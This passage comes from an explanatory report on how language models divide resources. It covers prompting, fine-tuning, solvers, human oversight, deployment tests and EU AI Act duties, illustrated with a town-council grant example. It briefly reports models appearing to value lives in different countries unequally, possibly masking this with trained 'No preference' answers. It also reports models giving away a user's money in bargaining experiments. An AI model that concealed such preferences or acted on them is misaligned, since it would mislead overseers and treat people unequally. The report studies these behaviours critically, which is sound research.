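where N is the number of people saved. The exchange rate comes from finding the numbers of people in two countries that have the same utility. If both curves have the same slope a, then

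N₁ / N₂ = exp((b₂ − b₁) / a)

The slope a therefore strongly affects the exchange rate. An exchange rate of ten to one requires a difference of 2.3 between the two values of b when a = 1, but only 0.58 when a = 0.25. A model whose choices depend little on how many people are saved can appear to have an extreme exchange rate even if its preference between countries is slight.

Results also depend on whether the model is forced to choose. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) repeated the comparison of countries with GPT-4o on two rating scales. On a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, GPT-4o answered "No preference" for every pair of the 11 countries. On a four-point scale without the midpoint, it again favoured some countries over others. In the kidney study, by contrast, GPT-4o almost never took the neutral option. It seems to have treated age and drinking, but not nationality, as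 reasons to choose between people.

The neutral answers don't fully refute the original claim. Mazeika and colleagues had noted that a model may deny such a preference when asked outright, and "No preference" could be a reply learned in training that hides a real preference. The rating-scale test also didn't estimate exchange rates, so it doesn't show what GPT-4o would do if it could save one person in Japan or five in the United States and had a neutral option.

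Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, tested whether such estimates stay the same when the task changes. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 30B, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 50 outcomes, including deaths averted and years of life added in seven world regions. The models made the same forced choices with no stated task and while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script.

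The order of outcomes stayed much the same, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between tasks. The exchange rates were less stable. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five tasks was 2.47 times the lowest, so a rate of ten to one in one task could be about four to one in another. In a related test, Llama 3.3 70B compared countries on traits such as culture and democracy, and paraphrasing a question or changing the temperature had much smaller effects.

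For the 14 outcomes about human life, the average correlation between tasks was 0.80 for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen, 0.85 for Llama 3.3 70B, 0.95 for Mistral and 0.98 for Claude. A model that always ranked an averted death above an added year of life, but ordered the regions at random, would score about 0.75, so there is only weak evidence that the Llama models and Qwen ordered the regions consistently. Claude and Mistral seem to have done so. Some models may therefore consistently weight regions unequally, even though the size of any particular exchange rate is not stable.

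It is also unclear whether these preferences affect anything besides the choices used to estimate them. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), models produced work linked to outcomes with high or low estimated utility, including saving people of different nationalities and religions. Judges compared the quality of the work without knowing which outcome it was linked to. Across 8,400 comparisons, the models did no better work for the outcomes they supposedly preferred. But a model could work equally hard for everyone and still favour some people when choosing whom to save.

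## Instructing or training a model to follow a chosen principle

Users who want a particular principle can give the model a persona that cares about it, state it as the task, train the model on examples, or have the model write a program that calculates the answer. Any of these methods can fail, either because the model still favours something else, such as a large total, or because it adopts the principle but cannot find an allocation that satisfies it.

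### Personas and direct instructions

Hosseini and Khanna varied the last line of the prompt for their four 2024 models. One version gave the model a persona that cared about a single principle. Another stated the principle as the task, for example to find the allocation in which everyone values their own bundle equally. The table shows how often the answers satisfied the intended principle, averaged over four problems: the Ruth and Karl problem, cases 2 and 7, and either case 5 (for equality) or case 3 (for the other principles).

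| | Perfectly equal | Maximin | Envy-free | Largest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, persona | 17.5% | 37.3% | 26.3% | 67.3% |
| GPT-4o, instruction | 17.3% | 48.3% | 34.3% | 47.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, persona | 3.3% | 30.8% | 25.3% | 99.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, instruction | 5.0% | 61.8% | 28.3% | 94.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, persona | 3.5% | 15.8% | 19.8% | 64.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, instruction | 1.0% | 27.0% | 14.5% | 70.8% |
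| Llama 3 70B, persona | 0.5% | 4.8% | 6.3% | 68.0% |
| Llama 3 70B, instruction | 2.0% | 12.3% | 6.0% | 63.0% |

The models did best when told to maximize total value, which can be done by giving each good to whoever values it most. They did worst when told to aim for equality, which requires comparing whole bundles of goods. Difficulty therefore explains much of the pattern, but not all of it, because GPT-4o reached the largest total in fewer than half its answers when told to, even though this doesn't require searching through possible allocations.

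Hosseini and Khanna's finding that personas and instructions produce similar results holds for equality but not for maximin. All four models did better on maximin when it was stated as a task, and Claude's success rate doubled.

Claude's answers to case 7, with three goods and 5 units of money, show how much a task's wording can matter. Only one allocation maximises the lowest utility, and it is also the perfectly equal one, with a utility of 45 for each person. Claude found it in 77 of 100 answers when told to make the worst-off person as well off as possible, but in only 2 when told to give everyone the same utility. Perhaps the maximin wording, unlike the equality wording, suggested handing out the goods and then giving the money to whoever has least. GPT-4o did about equally well with both instructions, finding the allocation in 40 and 37 answers respectively.

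Some failures look more like a refusal to do what the principle requires. Ruth and Karl can avoid envy only if the planner throws away a good that at least one of them values highly. When told to avoid envy, GPT-4o found such an allocation in 52 of 100 answers, but Gemini did so in 7, Claude in 5 and Llama in 1. The allocation is easy to find, because it is enough to give each person their favourite good and discard the third. Gemini, Claude and Llama may have assumed they should hand out everything.

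Personas can also be too vague to pick out a principle. In *Fair Like Us?*, telling Gemini 2.5 Pro that it was generous made it accept smaller shares more often. But when it could see all the bundles, the same persona cut the rate at which it accepted or kept envy-free shares from 99% to 69%. A generous person might accept a smaller share or give away a fair one, and the persona doesn't specify which.

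Newer models can follow an equality persona closely when the task requires little search. The three 2026 models did so in the simple games and one-off choices set by Abels and colleagues.

### Leaving out the word "fair"

Cookson and colleagues tested whether a model follows a criterion better if the prompt doesn't call it fairness. They gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro random problems with five people and 15 goods, and used three versions of the goal:

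- The default version asked for a fair allocation and did not define "fair".
- The fairness version asked for an allocation that is envy-free up to one good, and introduced this as a fairness criterion with a mathematical definition.
- The puzzle version set the same mathematical condition but did not mention fairness or the allocation of goods.

As before, the researchers varied how much the sums of people's values differed. Larger differences increase the conflict between low envy and a high total, but they don't make low envy much harder to achieve, since people can still take turns picking. If a model's envy score drops as the differences grow, it is probably because the model is still pursuing a high total.

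All three models produced less envy with the fairness version than with the default, but their scores still dropped as the differences grew. GPT-4o's and Gemini's scores stayed steady with the puzzle version. Cookson and colleagues attribute this to the word "fairness", which they say leads a model to mix the stated criterion with its prior ideas of what is fair. They recommend giving the criterion as a mathematical objective and leaving the word out.

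Here are two prompts that differ only in this respect:

> Divide three goods fairly between Ruth and Karl. A division is fair if the smaller of their two totals is as large as possible. Ruth values the goods at 45, 20 and 35. Karl values them at 35, 40 and 25.

> Divide three goods between Ruth and Karl so that the smaller of their two totals is as large as possible. Ruth values the goods at 45, 20 and 35. Karl values them at 35, 40 and 25.

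The right answer to both prompts is (45, 65). A model that answered (80, 40) to the first and (45, 65) to the second would be applying its own standard of fairness instead of the definition.

The experiment did not isolate the word "fair", because the puzzle version also removed the people and the goods. A model may favour a high total because the prompt involves people's welfare, whether or not it says "fair". Prompts like the two above would show how much the word alone matters. The same effect may have lowered the success rates in the table, because Hosseini and Khanna changed only the last line of a prompt that opened with people asking for "a fair allocation".

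Claude's behavior is harder to explain. It still gave up low envy for a high total in the puzzle version, where it couldn't have been trying to raise anyone's welfare. It may have assigned each item to whoever had the biggest number, out of habit or because it knew no better method. The models also had to answer without writing out any reasoning, which makes this kind of calculation much harder. Under all three versions of the goal, scores fell as the number of people grew, which suggests that the models had trouble finding a solution even when they accepted the criterion.

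### Fine-tuning with low-rank adaptation

Prompts can considerably change how a model divides resources, as the promises and threats to the mayors showed, but Shi and colleagues want methods that go beyond prompting. One option is to train a model on human decisions.

A language model stores what it has learned in large tables of numbers called weights. Full fine-tuning adjusts all of them, which takes a lot of memory and computing power. *Low-rank adaptation*, or LoRA, leaves the original tables alone and trains a small correction to each. If W is one of the tables, the model uses

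W + s·B·A

in its place, where B is a tall, narrow table, A is a short, wide one, and s is a fixed scaling number. Suppose W has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, or 25 million numbers. If B has 32 columns and A has 32 rows, they contain 320,000 numbers between them, about 1.3% as many. Training adjusts only these numbers, in whatever direction makes the human answer to each example more likely.

### Training on kidney choices

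Dickerson and colleagues fine-tuned four open models with LoRA. In their data, 132 people each made 40 choices between two kidney patients described by age, drinking and number of dependents. The researchers trained the models on each person's first 30 choices, 3,960 in all, and tested them on the remaining ten. In a second dataset, people could also choose to flip a coin. The table shows the percentage of human choices that each model predicted correctly before and after training. For comparison, it includes a decision tree, a simple program that sorts cases with a series of questions about the numbers.

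| | Two patients | Two patients or a coin flip |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 54.3 → 69.3 | 40.9 → 57.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.9 → 73.6 | 45.9 → 59.4 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 58.0 → 76.7 | 45.2 → 65.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56.1 → 72.1 | 41.4 → 56.4 |
| Decision tree | 77.6 | 64.4 |

Before training, the models did little better than random guessing on the two-patient choices. Afterwards, Qwen did about as well as the decision tree. The models also shifted towards people's priorities, choosing lighter drinkers more often and patients with fewer dependents less often.

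None of the models flipped a coin before training. They did so often afterwards, but they had not learned when people do. More than 60% of their flips came in cases where the person had chosen a patient, and they did not flip in more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped a coin.

Training also taught the models about the group rather than any individual in it. Dickerson and colleagues tried to teach individual preferences by putting examples of decisions in the prompt, which takes fewer resources than training, but the models still failed to reproduce those preferences.

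### Training on judgements of fair shares

Han and colleagues used the same technique on the pirates' answers, training on 1,190 and testing on 310. Versions 3 and 5 of the task offered a swap, and the others asked whether the share was acceptable. The table shows the percentage of human answers that each model matched before and after training. The last row shows the result of always giving the most common human answer to each question.

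| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 (swap) | Version 4 | Version 5 (swap) | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 14B | 55.7 → 78.7 | 27.4 → 79.5 | 80.6 → 88.1 | 5.7 → 64.2 | 60.7 → 53.6 | 46.0 → 72.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 32.8 → 70.5 | 79.5 → 79.5 | 70.1 → 16.4 | 37.7 → 64.2 | 58.2 → 17.9 | 55.7 → 49.7 |
| Most common answer | 88.5 | 84.9 | 88.1 | 79.2 | 66.1 | 81.4 |

In versions 2 and 4, Phi-4 had started to answer "yes" every time, which made it appear to have improved a great deal. Han and colleagues conclude that it was copying the most common human answer and had not learned to tell fair shares from unfair ones.

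That is a fair description, though little in the data would have trained Phi-4 to do anything else. In versions 2 and 4, most people said yes to every kind of share, even the ones that met only the weaker standards. The scoring also rewards always giving the majority answer. If 70% of people say yes to a question, a model that always says yes matches 70% of them, while a model that says yes at random 70% of the time matches only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58%. Version 1 is a better test, because most people rejected the small shares there. Phi-4 already rejected those before training, but it also rejected nearly all the other shares below a quarter of the total, most of which people accepted. Its gain of 23 percentage points in that version therefore probably came from accepting more of these other shares. The score alone doesn't show whether it still rejected the small ones after training.

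On the swap questions, Gemma 3 matched only 16% and 18% of the human answers, while picking one of the four bundles at random would match at least 25%. Results this poor look like a malfunction. Perhaps the model had learned to answer "yes" so strongly that it did so even when the question asked for a pirate's name. Reading its answers would show whether this happened.

### Why the results differ

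The choice of model can't fully explain the different results, because both studies included Gemma 3 27B. Training raised its accuracy by 16 percentage points on the two-patient kidney choices and lowered it by 40 to 54 points on the swap questions.

Han and colleagues blame the size of the dataset, which had less than a third as many training examples as the kidney data. These examples were spread over five versions of the task, with an average of about 240 each, while the kidney examples all had the same form.

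The pirates' task was also more complicated. A kidney choice depends on six facts, three about each of two patients. A pirate has values for ten items and may see four bundles, along with what other people think some of them are worth. A model could learn how people weigh a patient's drinking from a few thousand examples, but in the pirates' task it must first do the right calculations and then learn how people judge the results.

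People disagreed in both studies, so a wider spread of opinion is probably not the main reason. The most common answer matched 81% of the pirates' judgements, while the best method in the kidney study predicted 78% of the two-patient choices. The 81% is slightly inflated because the most common answer was taken from the test answers themselves, and each question had only about four. The studies differed more in how well a model could score by always giving the same answer. Always saying "yes" matched 79.5% of the answers in version 2, whereas always choosing Patient A would presumably match about half the kidney choices.

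Finally, the kidney test may have been easier. Dickerson and colleagues split each person's choices by order, so a comparison that one person saw early and another saw late could be in both the training and test sets. Han and colleagues kept every test scenario out of the training data.

Researchers could distinguish between some of these explanations by training one model on only 1,190 kidney choices and another on pirates' answers with equal numbers of "yes" and "no". If the first model still improved, dataset size would not be the main problem.

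Neither study tried to teach a single principle. Human answers come from people who follow different principles, so a model trained on those answers learns a mixture. A researcher could instead teach maximin by generating thousands of problems, calculating the maximin allocation for each, and training the model on the problems and their solutions. Hosseini and Khanna suggest training on synthetic examples but warn that a model may do badly on problems unlike those in its training data.

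### Having the model write a program

A model that can write and run code doesn't have to find the allocation itself. It can describe the problem to a *solver*, a program that searches for the best solution and can prove that no better one exists. For maximin, with xᵢg equal to 1 if person i gets good g and 0 otherwise, the description is short:

maximise t, subject to

- (sum over goods g of vᵢg·xᵢg) ≥ t for every person i
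- (sum over people i of xᵢg) ≤ 1 for every good g

where vᵢg is person i's value for good g. The first condition makes t no larger than anyone's utility, and the second stops the planner from giving the same good to two people. For Ruth and Karl, the solver would return t = 45 and the allocation (45, 65).

If the model writes a correct program like this, it doesn't have to find the allocation itself, at least for problems the solver can finish. The program also makes it easier to see whether the model has followed the principle. If the model has replaced t with the sum of utilities, a user can find the mistake in the first line.

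A solver also optimises only the objective it is given. If the program only minimises the gap between Ruth and Karl, the solver may discard everything, since the gap is zero when both get nothing. The user therefore has to add a second objective, such as choosing the equal allocation with the largest total.

In the closest test from 2026, Hosseini and colleagues gave GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and gpt-oss-120b problems with ranked preferences. Running code helped mostly because the models could try every possibility in small problems. In larger ones, they used rough search methods. Trying every possibility soon becomes impossible. There are about 3.6 million ways to give ten objects to ten people, one each, and more than 10¹⁵⁷ ways to do the same with 100 objects and 100 people.

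These problems don't require such a search. For instance, when people have strict rankings, a planner can reach a Pareto efficient allocation by letting them take turns choosing one object each, in any order. The models could run any program they wrote, so the remaining difficulty was choosing a good method. Telling a model what was wrong with its answer and letting it try again also helped, but had similar limits.

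Sometimes no allocation satisfies the principle. Hosseini and colleagues found that models recognised impossible problems more often when the prompt allowed them to report that there was no solution, but they then also called solvable problems impossible. An exact solver avoids both mistakes if it has time to finish. For example, it would report that all three goods can't be divided between Ruth and Karl without causing envy.

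The study used rankings, so it doesn't show how reliably these models would write the maximin program above. Writing that program is a standard exercise and should be easier than choosing the right algorithm for an unfamiliar matching problem.

Cookson and colleagues suggest having the model prepare the numbers and a conventional algorithm calculate the allocation. Suppose Ruth values each of two sofas at 40 but has room for only one. An algorithm that adds up values would count the pair as 80, while a model that had read her description could correct this to 40. The model would not choose the principle, but its numbers could still affect the result, especially if the algorithm were utilitarian and so depended on the scale of each person's values.

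## What the evidence implies for delegating allocation decisions

Someone who asks a model to divide a budget may be delegating three jobs: choosing a principle, assessing the recipients' circumstances, and calculating the division. An organisation can delegate some of these and keep the others. In the experiments, models often changed principle when the wording of the request changed. The 2024 models also made many calculation mistakes, although a model that can pass the problem to a solver should avoid most of them. Much less is known about how well models assess circumstances, because most prompts supplied the numbers.

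### A small grant budget

Suppose a town council has €12,000 for community grants. A football club wants €8,000 to take on 160 children, a lunch club for older people wants €6,000 to serve 90 members, and a night shelter wants €6,000 for 30 extra beds over the winter. The requests add up to €20,000. If a smaller grant helps proportionally fewer people, four reasonable rules lead to four different divisions:

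| Rule | Football club | Lunch club | Shelter | People helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help the most people | €8,000 | €4,000 | €0 | 220 |
| Fund the same share of each request | €4,800 | €3,600 | €3,600 | 168 |
| Give each applicant the same sum | €4,000 | €4,000 | €4,000 | 160 |
| Put the neediest first | €0 | €6,000 | €6,000 | 120 |

Helping the most people is utilitarian if each person helped counts as one unit of utility. Funding the same share of each request, here 60%, is maximin if an applicant's utility is the share of its request that the council pays.

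The result also depends on whether somebody reading the applications counts the people served or the number of times they are served. Over a winter of 120 nights, the shelter's 30 beds provide 3,600 nights of shelter. If the lunch club serves its 90 members once a week for 30 weeks, and the football club trains its 160 children 20 times, €1,000 buys 600 nights, 450 lunches or 400 places at training. A council that maximised the number of times people are served would fund the shelter and the lunch club in full and give the football club nothing. Putting the neediest first would produce the same division, although this council would still be maximising a total.

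### Letting the model decide

The council could give the model all three applications, ask for a fair division and pay whatever it proposes. The best argument for this is that a small decision may not be worth a committee's time, and the shelter loses nights while it waits. A model can also respond to facts that nobody planned for. For example, the shelter might mention on the last page of its application that it can't open the extra room for fewer than 20 beds. Funding 60% of each request would pay for only 18, so the shelter's €3,600 would help nobody. A model that read the whole application could notice this and adjust the grants.

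The main objection is that the council wouldn't know which rule it was adopting. When Hosseini and Khanna asked their 2024 models for the "most desirable" allocation instead of the fairest, the models moved towards the largest total. A clerk could likewise change the council's policy by changing one word in the prompt. This matters less when flatmates divide chores, because they can see the result, object and try again.

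### Letting a person decide on the model's advice

The model could instead recommend a division and leave the decision to a grants officer. The officer may know things that aren't in the applications, such as the football club's large savings, and can correct a misreading before any money goes out. Applicants also have somebody to complain to.

This only works if the officer really decides. People tend to rely too much on a machine's output, which researchers call *automation bias*. The European Union's AI Act names this bias, and *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal consequences. One expert quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* complained that "too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea".

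What the officer is asked also matters. In the pirate experiment, people were far more likely to accept a share than to keep it when offered a swap. An officer who only has to approve a recommendation might likewise accept a division they would never have proposed.

A better procedure is to show the officer all four divisions, with the rule behind each, before showing any recommendation. Whoever draws up the list still has some influence, since the officer is unlikely to choose a rule that isn't on it. The council can also test the human check by mixing a few deliberately bad recommendations into a trial run. If the officer approves them, the check isn't working.

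### Letting people choose the principle and an algorithm divide

The council could also vote on a rule before the applications arrive, such as making the lowest funded share as high as possible without giving anyone a grant too small to use. The model would then extract the sum requested, the number of people and the smallest useful grant from each application, and a solver would calculate the grants. With the shelter's minimum of €4,000, the solver would give €4,571 to the football club, €3,429 to the lunch club and €4,000 to the shelter.

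Everyone can see the rule, so voters can object to it and applicants can check the arithmetic. The same inputs also always produce the same division. The model is still useful because people rarely describe their needs in a form that an algorithm can use. *Fair Like Us?* calls models a "natural bridge" between what people write and formal methods, and contrasts them with older decision systems, whose explicit rules people can audit.

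However, the solver accounts for the shelter's minimum only if somebody included it on the form. Applicants can also exploit a published rule. If the council paid the same share of every request and the football club doubled its request to €16,000, the club's grant would rise from €4,800 to €6,857. If the model filled in "nights" for one applicant and "people" for another, a rule that maximised the total would add nights to people.

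For a public fund that runs every year, this arrangement still seems best, because its weak points are easier to find and fix. The council can send applicants the figures the model took from their applications and let them correct mistakes. An officer can check any request that looks inflated.

### What people think a model may do for them

People may still consider a workable arrangement improper. The January 2026 study by Niszczota and Antoniou measured how appropriate people consider a model's decisions when it plays an economic game on somebody's behalf. Each participant rated all 11 ways of splitting 10 units of money, from giving nothing to giving everything, on a scale of four evenly spaced points from "very socially inappropriate" (−1) to "very socially appropriate" (+1). Participants could earn a bonus by matching the most common rating in their group, so the study measured what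 they thought others would approve of.

In September 2025, 1,153 people in the UK rated splits in the dictator game. About half rated splits made by a person, and the rest rated splits that a person had delegated to a model. In October, 1,505 people in the US rated refusals in the ultimatum game, where either both players were people or a model stood in for the proposer or the responder.

The table shows how much the average rating changed when a model replaced a person.

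| Amount for the other player | 0 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model makes the split as dictator | −0.10 | −0.17 | −0.21 | −0.20 | −0.12 | −0.06 | +0.07 |
| Model refuses a person's offer | −0.11 | −0.09 | +0.02 | +0.06 | +0.05 | +0.02 | −0.01 |
| Person refuses a model's offer | −0.09 | −0.04 | +0.08 | +0.06 | +0.12 | +0.15 | +0.17 |

Participants rated an equal split the most appropriate choice for both human and model dictators. But they rated the model's splits lower than the same splits by a human for every amount from 0 to 7, and the differences were significant. A change of −0.20 would result if three in ten people lowered their rating by one step. The equal split's rating fell about as much as any other, so part of the objection seems to be to the delegation itself rather than to the division.

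None of the changes was significant when a model refused an offer. Participants found it more appropriate to refuse an offer of 6 or more when it came from a model than when it came from a person. Niszczota and Antoniou suggest that people don't want a model to be stingy when it alone decides, or too generous with the money of the person it represents. By that standard, it would also be improper for a model to give away most of its user's money, as some did in the bargaining experiments.

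These results are more relevant to personal assistants than to grant officers. The model always acted for somebody who kept the rest of the money, whereas a grant officer divides money among others. The participants all came from two rich Western countries, and they rated behaviour that didn't affect them. In an experiment by Borthakur and colleagues that the study cites, people were more likely to refuse low offers from an AI than from a person, but participants here didn't consider it more appropriate to refuse an AI's low offer than a person's.

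### One model in many institutions

A council that tests a model only on the applications it receives will not see what happens when every other funder uses the same model. Suppose ten foundations each fund 30% of applicants, and everyone applies to all ten. If the foundations decide independently, an applicant has a 2.8% chance (0.7^10) of being refused by all ten. If they all use one model that always gives the same answer about the same person, 70% of applicants are refused by all ten.

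Each foundation makes as many grants as before, so nothing looks wrong in its own records. But applicants share the grants much more unequally. The Gini coefficient for grants per applicant is about 0.27 when the foundations decide independently and 0.7 when they use the same model.

Treating like cases alike is part of fairness, and an applicant's result should not depend on which official reads the application. That is a good reason for uniform eligibility rules, but a much weaker reason to decide every close call the same way, because an applicant who narrowly loses once would then be turned down everywhere they apply.

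The calculation also exaggerates the contrast. Human panels share guidelines and prejudices, so their decisions aren't independent. Institutions that use the same model may still reach different decisions, because they may write different prompts and the earlier experiments showed that wording and order can change an answer. That variation isn't fair either if an applicant gets a grant only because one foundation listed the names in a different order. None of the experiments described so far followed the same applicants through several institutions, so the size of the effect is unknown.

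### Lotteries and abstention

Models usually gave the same answer every time they were asked who should get a kidney, even in cases where many people disagreed. Dickerson and colleagues argue that this hides reasonable disagreement. A patient who sees only one consistent answer may take it as authoritative and find it harder to contest.

Drawing lots could be a way to respect such disagreement when claims are close. Suppose two grant applications score 71 and 70, and the scores could easily be wrong by five points. A lottery lowers the winner's expected score by only half a point and gives both applicants an equal chance. If each of the ten foundations held its own draw among close candidates, the same people would no longer lose everywhere.

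Lotteries are harder to defend when one claim is clearly stronger, as Ana's was in the kidney example if the criterion is years of life. A lottery also can't settle a dispute about principles. The council could pick one of the four divisions at random, but the football club could reasonably ask why chance should decide where its grant falls between nothing and €8,000.

If there is a lottery, an ordinary random-number program should make the draw. Some models picked whichever patient came first, and a model that does this when told to choose at random would make the lottery unfair.

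The model could also abstain and pass the case to a person. The council needs a rule for when this should happen, one that sends hard cases to a person but still leaves the model enough cases to save work. For instance, the system could calculate the division under each principle that the council considers legitimate, and ask for a human decision if switching from one principle to another would move more than 10% of the budget between recipients.

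### Is agreement with people enough?

Many experiments scored models by how often their choices matched those of human subjects. Agreement has some value, because people are more likely to accept a division that fits their own sense of fairness. But a majority can be prejudiced, and a model trained on its choices would learn the prejudice. The average human choice also depends on whom the researchers asked (MBA students tolerated more inequality than other Americans), and no experiment can show which group was right.

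A model that disagrees with people isn't always wrong either. Models drew lots instead of favouring the patient with no history of unhealthy behaviour. Whether that was wrong depends on whether past behaviour should count, and a tally of human answers can't settle that. When a model's choices differ greatly from human judgement, the people who run the system have good reason to examine those choices, and they then have to argue about the principle.

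Defenders of delegation can reply that human allocators are also inconsistent and biased. Dickerson and colleagues cite several studies in which people's kidney allocation choices were hesitant and unstable even under controlled conditions. The fair comparison is therefore between the model and the committee that would otherwise decide, with its fatigue and favouritism, rather than an ideal judge.

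The fact that human decision-makers also make errors is a strong reply to anyone who rejects a model for being imperfect, but it doesn't show that a particular model is better than a particular committee. A bias in a widely used model also affects far more cases than the bias of one official, which is limited to the cases that official handles. However, a model is much easier to test thoroughly. A council can run thousands of invented applications through it before using it on real ones, which would be impractical with a committee.

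### A test to run before deployment

The council should write down beforehand which changes to a case ought to change the division and which ought not to. It can then make one change at a time:

| Change | What a consistent model should do |
|---|---|
| New numbers on which the principles disagree | Follow the same principle each time |
| Different wording, order, layout or answer format | Give the same division |
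| Every sum multiplied by 10 or 1,000 | Give the same percentages |
| Names and nationalities swapped between applications | Give each project the same grant as before |

The test cases should resemble real applications. In Lukk's experiment, names made a larger difference when the requests also described different situations, so a test that used only identical requests could miss most of the bias. The council should also test with both open questions and lists of options, because some models favoured different divisions in the two formats.

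A simple measure of instability is the share of the budget that moves between recipients when the prompt is reworded. If the model allocates €8,000, €4,000 and €0 under one wording and €4,800, €3,600 and €3,600 under another, the shelter gains €3,600 from the other two recipients, which is 30% of the budget. A model's answers can vary even when the prompt stays the same, so the council should first repeat the original prompt many times and treat a change of wording as important only if it moves more money than repetition does.

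Showing that failures are rare takes many tests. If the model passes all n independent tests, its true failure rate is probably below 3/n (with 95% confidence). To be fairly sure that swapping names changes fewer than 1% of decisions, the council needs about 300 swaps in which no decision changes.

Some changes may be legitimate. A project that can use €4,000 might have no use for €4 million, so the applications used to test larger sums have to make sense at that scale. The council should also give part of the test to its own committee for comparison, and repeat the whole test whenever the supplier updates the model.

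The results can help the council choose an arrangement. A model that applies different principles to similar cases shouldn't choose the principle, but it might still read applications well. A model that changes its figures when the names change shouldn't read applications either, at least until somebody removes the names and repeats the test. Passing shows only that a model is consistent, since a model that always gave everything to the largest club could pass every row.

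### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act sets extra requirements for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. These include systems that help public authorities decide who gets essential benefits and services, and systems for emergency triage. Recital 58 explains that applicants for public benefits typically depend on them and are in a vulnerable position relative to the authority.

A high-risk system is still high-risk when a person makes the final decision. The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of examples, lists a system as high-risk if it recommends to a case handler whether to grant unemployment benefit. It also lists systems that divide limited home-care hours among people who qualify and systems that rank patients in an emergency department.

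In the examples, models that only prepare information are more likely to be exempt. A system that summarises medical reports for a case handler can be exempt if the handler must review the information before deciding, and so can one that translates applications. A chatbot that tells the handler an applicant's age can be exempt, but one that answers legal questions about the applicant's eligibility is high-risk. So a model that copied facts from benefit applications into a form for a person to check might be exempt from the stricter rules, while one that scored each applicant's urgency probably would not. The town's grant fund is probably outside this category, because its applicants are organisations and the category concerns benefits for individuals.

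The main duties for a public authority are these:

- *Article 14* requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively.
- *Article 26* requires public authorities to register their use of the system. They must also tell people when it makes or assists decisions about them, according to a summary by VDE, a German technical association.
- *Article 27* requires an assessment before first use that covers who could be affected, what harm they could suffer, how people will oversee the system and how complaints will work.
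- *Article 86* gives people who believe that a decision has seriously harmed them a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

None of these four articles specifies which principle an authority must apply, so a system could comply with all of them and be utilitarian, maximin or something else. But the duty to explain favours explicit rules. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview says that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a decision. With a published formula and a list of inputs, an authority could at least show the applicant how it reached the result.

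Oversight may be the hardest duty to verify. The Act requires staff to stay aware of their tendency to rely too much on the system, and *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) warns that traditional compliance tests can't easily check such requirements. The paper also notes that Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa already have similar but less specific rules on human involvement.

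Most of the EU duties don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for benefits, triage and the other uses on the same list, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). By late October 2026 only one standard had appeared, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline.

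The Act's right to an explanation was not postponed, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those also start in December 2027. It is therefore unclear whether anybody can use the right before then. If a system is already in use by December 2027 and its design does not change significantly, public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make it comply. A benefits system introduced in early 2027 could therefore run for more than three years before these duties apply. During that time, the EU's general data protection law still restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect a person.
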